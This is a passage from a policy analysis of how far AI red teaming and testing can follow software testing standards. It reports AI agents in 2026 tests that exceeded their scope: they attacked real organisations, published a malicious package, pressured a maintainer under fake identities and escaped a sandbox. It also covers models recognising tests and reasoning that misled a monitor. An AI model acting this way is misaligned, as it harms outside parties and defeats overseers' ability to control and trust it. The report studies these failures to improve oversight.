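CISA's approach has gone furthest in international standards. In November 2025, the standards organisations ISO and IEC published *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2*, a technical specification on how to apply the ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 software testing series to AI. Spring and Bawa mention this series in their footnotes. ISO/IEC's committees on AI and on software engineering prepared the specification jointly.

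The ISO/IEC specification is organised much as CISA would want. Testers keep the software standards' processes and paperwork, and choose tests according to the system's risks. The specification adds specialist tests of data quality and AI models, and specialist measures of test coverage. In Spring and Bawa's terms, the strategy and operations stay the same and most of the additions are tactical. A team that already follows the 29119 series could use its existing test plans and reports for the email assistant and add checks on the model and its training data.

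The companion documents closest to red teaming were less advanced at their last recorded stages. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7* is to cover red teaming itself, with methods that follow the software testing processes "as appropriate". ISO/IEC registered the project in April 2025 and, according to the German standards body's listing, gave it to a joint working group of the AI and software engineering committees. A working group has prepared a draft of Part 8, on systems that generate text from prompts. Part 3, on verification and validation, is further along and reached the formal approval stage in February 2026.

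In July 2026, NIST's proposed TEVV standard was still an outline, though NIST had released a full public draft of the project's other standard, on documentation for AI systems. When the TEVV draft is ready, NIST will send it to the US committee that deals with ISO/IEC's AI work, with the aim of making it an ISO/IEC standard. If ISO/IEC takes it up, NIST will have no more influence over the result than any ordinary contributor.

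The outline only partly supports CISA's argument. NIST wants its terms to match those of other fields as closely as possible, which fits Spring and Bawa's advice. But NIST also warns that methods that test a system piece by piece are often hard to apply to AI or need adapting. Software engineers rely heavily on such methods, testing each unit of code separately and then testing whether the units work together. With a language model, knowing that each part works may reveal little about how the whole will behave.

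NIST is also writing guidance specifically for AI. In early 2026 it asked for comments on draft practices for automated benchmark tests of language models, and it took comments on its TEVV-Athlon framework until 6 October. Spring and Bawa could reasonably call both tactical.

### CISA's position and the dispute over testers

CISA was losing prominence in AI policy while standards bodies were moving in its direction. In 2024 it was a founding member of the government's taskforce on testing advanced models. Two years later the White House set up a new AI task force to deal with cybersecurity risks. Geller (2026) reported on 2 November, in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that CISA was missing from public discussions of the new group. Experts told Geller that without CISA the task force could have trouble working with the companies that run critical infrastructure. CISA still has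 some role, since in October it issued joint guidance on AI test environments with the National Security Agency and CAISSI (formerly CAISI).

The question of who should do the testing has become more pointed since the escapes of summer 2026. Johnson reports that critics think Anthropic and OpenAI depend too much on a few little-known organisations to test their models and respond to incidents. They include METR, a nonprofit that measures what advanced models can do on their own, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. The critics ask why the developers don't hire established cybersecurity or incident response firms.

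Johnson includes no reply from either organisation to this criticism. On a related subject, the article cites METR's president, Chris Painter, who told Congress in October that developers had come to rely almost entirely on AI systems to monitor and restrain the models they were testing, because there was too much data for people to go through. His statement suggests METR shares some of the critics' worries about security, but it doesn't explain why METR should be doing the work.

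Spring and Bawa's definition doesn't settle who should do the testing, because a security firm and a research nonprofit can both be third parties. Sinha and colleagues would accept either a security team with added AI expertise or an AI team with added security expertise. On their view, the critics are right that developers should use security professionals more, but it doesn't follow that security professionals should replace the specialists.

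The critics also treat two different jobs as one. A security firm is the obvious choice to investigate a break-in such as the summer's attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because it already does this work for other clients. Testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon requires different knowledge, and Sinha and colleagues advise even cyber red teams to consult a virologist for it.

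## Why some evaluators want more than software testing

No leading AI safety evaluator, meaning a body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities or behaviour, seems to have replied to Spring and Bawa directly. But evaluators and other researchers have written about the same question and given several reasons to doubt that software testing is enough. A general-purpose model has no complete list of requirements, it may recognise that it is being tested, its flaws may have no fix, and testing it can harm people who aren't involved. Some of these researchers would agree with much of the blog post.

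### Testing without a full specification

The developer of a general-purpose model can't specify everything the model should do for every possible user, so an evaluator has no complete set of requirements to verify it against.

Evaluators often also want to know the most that a model can do. Testing for this is called capability elicitation. To find out whether a model could help someone break into a power company's network, an evaluator gives it good tools and many attempts, and may switch off its safety filters. The result is an estimate of ability rather than a pass or fail. A poor result is ambiguous, because the model may lack the ability or the evaluator may not have tried hard enough. Software engineers sometimes look for a maximum too, for instance by sending a website more and more traffic until it fails, but they know in advance what they are measuring.

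CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on AI testing in December 2024, the month after the blog post appeared, with people from universities, government and companies. It reported that people often use "red-teaming" and "capability elicitation" interchangeably. But the two support different conclusions. If a red team gets a chatbot to describe how to make a weapon, the safeguards have failed, but the instructions may still be useless. CSET suggests that tests of a model's safeguards should perhaps always include a version of the same model without them, for comparison.

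CSET also warns that people treat red teaming as a guarantee. Red teaming can prove that a weakness exists, but a team that finds nothing in a month has shown only that those testers, using those methods, didn't find one in that time. CSET says that red teaming has the same limit in cybersecurity, where it measures security without improving it. The warning therefore applies to red teaming in general, and CISA could accept it without changing its position. Spring made much the same point in 2023 about fuzzers that find no vulnerabilities.

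The lack of a specification is a more serious problem for CISA's argument, but there is a reply. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), a paper about AI in defence, relies on the TEVV used for safety-critical systems, in which engineers verify a system against safety specifications. The paper describes what AI developers call red teaming as closer to stress testing, a verification technique using extreme or unusual inputs. If this is right, the sensible response to a missing specification is to write one before anyone relies on the model.

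CSET similarly suggests closely restricting what a model may do instead of listing what it may not. That would suit an agent that only handles refunds, but not a chatbot that a company sells as able to discuss anything. Governments also want to know what a model could do for someone who had removed the restrictions, and neither CSET's approach nor checking a product against its requirements can show that.

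In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) call for a new "evaluation ecosystem". Reva Schwartz had led ARIA, which ran the kind of testing that Spring and Bawa recommend. The paper mainly criticises benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks that testers can score at scale. Benchmarks measure a system's immediate outputs, so they can show that a tool summarises medical notes accurately, for example, but not whether doctors who use it stop reading the notes. Schwartz and colleagues would start by asking the people affected what the tool is supposed to change, then use field tests and red teaming to see what does change.

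This challenges CISA's argument only in part. Schwartz and colleagues sort evaluation methods by the questions they can answer, and they accept that testing, evaluation, verification and validation can assess some longer-term effects, such as whether a summarising tool is valuable to its users. In their classification, only programme evaluation, which social scientists use to judge whether a scheme has worked, can also assess broad changes in employment. Their paper does conflict with CISA's advice on benchmarks. Spring and Bawa want evaluators to put effort into new tools and benchmarks, but Schwartz and colleagues think the field already relies too heavily on benchmarks.

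### Tests that a model can recognise

A language model's behaviour may change if it can tell a test from ordinary use, unlike a car's brakes, which work the same way whether or not an engineer is watching. The ability to tell the difference is called evaluation awareness.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured this ability in 12 models in *EvalDetectBench*. The team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, collected 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from evaluations and 333 from ordinary use. They showed each record to a model and asked questions such as whether the record looked like part of a benchmark or like real work. They chose up to five of 20 questions for each model, because questions that worked well on one model could work badly on another. A record's score was the share of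 the model's answers that indicated an evaluation.

The main measure is roughly the chance that a randomly chosen evaluation record scores higher than a randomly chosen one from ordinary use. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

These figures measure what models can recognise when asked, not whether they consider the question unprompted or act on the answer. Some of the cues also had little to do with testing. In a separate comparison, all six models rated text by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like ordinary use, and which model wrote a record explained about 11 per cent of the variation in scores.

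There is some evidence that recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could separate test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal activity of each of the six models examined. Li and colleagues cite other experiments in which models' safety-relevant behaviour changed when researchers altered such internal signals. METR (2026) raised this concern in its outside review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement was about how sensitive Anthropic's alignment tests were, and it thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the results.

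Ordinary software has also detected when it was being tested. In 2015 US regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and run their pollution controls fully only during the test. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. Software TEVV already covers this kind of check in real conditions, under validation.

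The comparison is weaker on how to remove the problem. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the rule, so investigators could look for it and the company could take it out. Nobody wrote a rule telling a language model to recognise tests, so its developer has no rule to delete. Road testing is also harder to imitate for language models. Researchers at OpenAI proposed in 2025 that testers take a real conversation, remove the last reply and have the model write a new one. Li and colleagues tried this and found that traces of the original model's style still affected how much a conversation looked like a test, even when they replaced several messages.

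Evaluation awareness is therefore hard to dismiss as a tactical matter, because it affects how much an organisation should rely on a good test result when deciding whether to release a model. Li and colleagues recommend that evaluators report each test's results alongside how easily the model could recognise it as a test, which software testers would rarely need to do.

### Flaws that nobody can patch

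Software teams usually test to find flaws and fix them. Sinha and colleagues admit that many of the best-known flaws in AI have no known fix. Researchers have known for over a decade that small changes to a picture can make an image classifier misidentify it, but they have made little progress in preventing this. A developer that has released a model for anyone to download can't repair the copies other people already have.

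Sinha and colleagues reply that security teams also have to manage flaws they can't remove. Spectre is a class of vulnerabilities in modern processors that engineers consider unpatchable in general. The Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to exchange routes for internet traffic, is insecure by design and too entrenched to replace. In both cases, engineers block particular attacks where they can, make others harder to carry out, and add layers of defence in case one fails. Sinha and colleagues recommend the same approach for AI, with products designed so that their security never depends on the model behaving perfectly.

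This shows that security teams have a strategy for permanent flaws. But Spectre and the routing protocol are exceptions, and Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that small code changes often fix ordinary vulnerabilities. If permanent flaws are common in models, an organisation should spend less on patching and more on limiting what a model can reach. Spring recommends building ordinary software to withstand attacks and distributing fixes quickly, and the first recommendation would then apply to models much better than the second.

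Individual jailbreaks may be easier to deal with. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, and that the problem is the lack of a safe, reliable way to tell them. Gleave runs FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, and Barton-Cooper works at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers. Their view is compatible with Sinha and colleagues', because a company can block one jailbreak while researchers go on finding others. On this question, the two people from AI safety also agree with CISA, since they want AI to have the disclosure system that cybersecurity built decades ago.

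Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, looked at 264 companies and found that 36 per cent had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities. Only 18 per cent explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI.

Two British agencies, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and UK AISI, have considered how to handle reports of safeguard bypasses, which are ways around the protections on an AI model. According to Professional Security, they started from the NCSC's existing toolkit for disclosing software vulnerabilities. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* lists some of their advice to developers, including defining the scope of a disclosure programme, dealing with known weaknesses before inviting reports, and making reports easy to track and reproduce.

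This disclosure process would also suit a company that sells accounting software, and it transferred to AI fairly easily. The difficulties specific to AI arise once someone reports a weakness, and the agencies were still unsure what a developer should do then. They asked how developers should mitigate the weakness, how to judge its severity without knowing where people will use the model, and how companies could cooperate on attacks that work against several models.

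### Tests that harm outsiders

Anthropic was among the developers whose models had attacked real organisations during tests. It published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* in July 2026 and followed it in September with a longer assessment that added a fourth incident. In each case, a Claude model was working on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to break into a fictional target's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompt said that the model had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misconfiguration.

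Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of customer or other production data. Another model, Claude Mythos 5, wrote a malicious software package and published it on PyPI, the public site from which most Python programmers install software. Fifteen real systems installed the package. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get into the company's database.

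Ordinary security practice would probably have prevented all four incidents. Anthropic believes they would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. It also says it would have helped to check every route to the internet beforehand and watch the logs during the tests. None of the prompts listed the systems the model was allowed to attack, although a cyber red team would settle that in its rules of engagement before starting. This is good evidence for CISA's advice, because a leading developer and a specialist testing company missed precautions that security testers take routinely.

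But isolation can fail. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had used a previously unknown vulnerability to escape an isolated test environment and then attacked Hugging Face.

Some evaluators also deliberately leave the internet connected during tests. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 test in which agents could go online because a capable human attacker could. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 actions outside the test's scope, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused.

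UK AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. It is now introducing monitoring that can block an action as it happens and finer controls on internet access. These are ordinary security measures too, but they create a problem that testers of ordinary software seldom face. Each restriction makes the test less like a real attack and may help the model recognise it as a test.

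Better security also would not have changed how the models behaved once they were online. In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models apparently believed that everything they could reach was simulated. It withdrew that account in September. It now thinks the models interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing, and pursued their task recklessly. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

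The model's reasoning would have misled an AI monitor as well. Anthropic later gave the record of the incident to a monitor it uses to look for dangerous behaviour, which flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions, but about half with the model's written reasoning removed. Security staff discovered UK AISI's incident in a more traditional way, through an alert about data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from.

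Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed how serious this behaviour could be. Anthropic has since built a simulated exercise that can be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model expressed the belief that at least part of the situation was fake. Evaluation awareness may therefore make a model behave either better or worse in a test than it would in reality, and Anthropic is unsure how far its results apply outside the simulation. Isolating a test protects everyone else from the model, but the evaluator still has to find out how the model will behave after release.

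### The October 2026 guidance

After these incidents, CISA returned to the subject with NIST and NSA in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). This is voluntary guidance for organisations that train or test "super intelligence", the US government's preferred term for AI by then. It builds explicitly on NIST's general cybersecurity framework and incident response guide. The agencies expect new technical solutions to change "the details of implementation", which is close to the 2024 position that AI calls for new tactics within an established strategy.

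But the guidance also says that the incidents "introduce novel considerations" for prevention, response and reporting that go beyond established cybersecurity practice, because AI agents are nondeterministic and can act on their own. Spring and Bawa had said little about autonomy. CISA has now put its name to a document that treats unpredictable behaviour as a difference between AI and other software, though Spring and Bawa had counted it as a similarity.

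The guidance also defines a new kind of event, a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and breaks the limits its operator set. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a system or its data is the target of a cybersecurity incident. The harm may not involve hacking. For example, an unauthorised payment made by an agent would count. Sinha and colleagues had made the same distinction a year earlier, writing that in concerns about misaligned agents, the software itself is the adversary. They said this was unlike most cybersecurity threats but saw a parallel with employees who turn against their employer.

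The guidance doesn't withdraw the blog post. CISA wrote the guidance with two other bodies, and it deals with managing incidents without discussing where AI TEVV belongs. But it changes more than tactics, because an organisation that follows it has to plan for harm that starts with the system it is testing, even without an outside attacker or misuse of the model.
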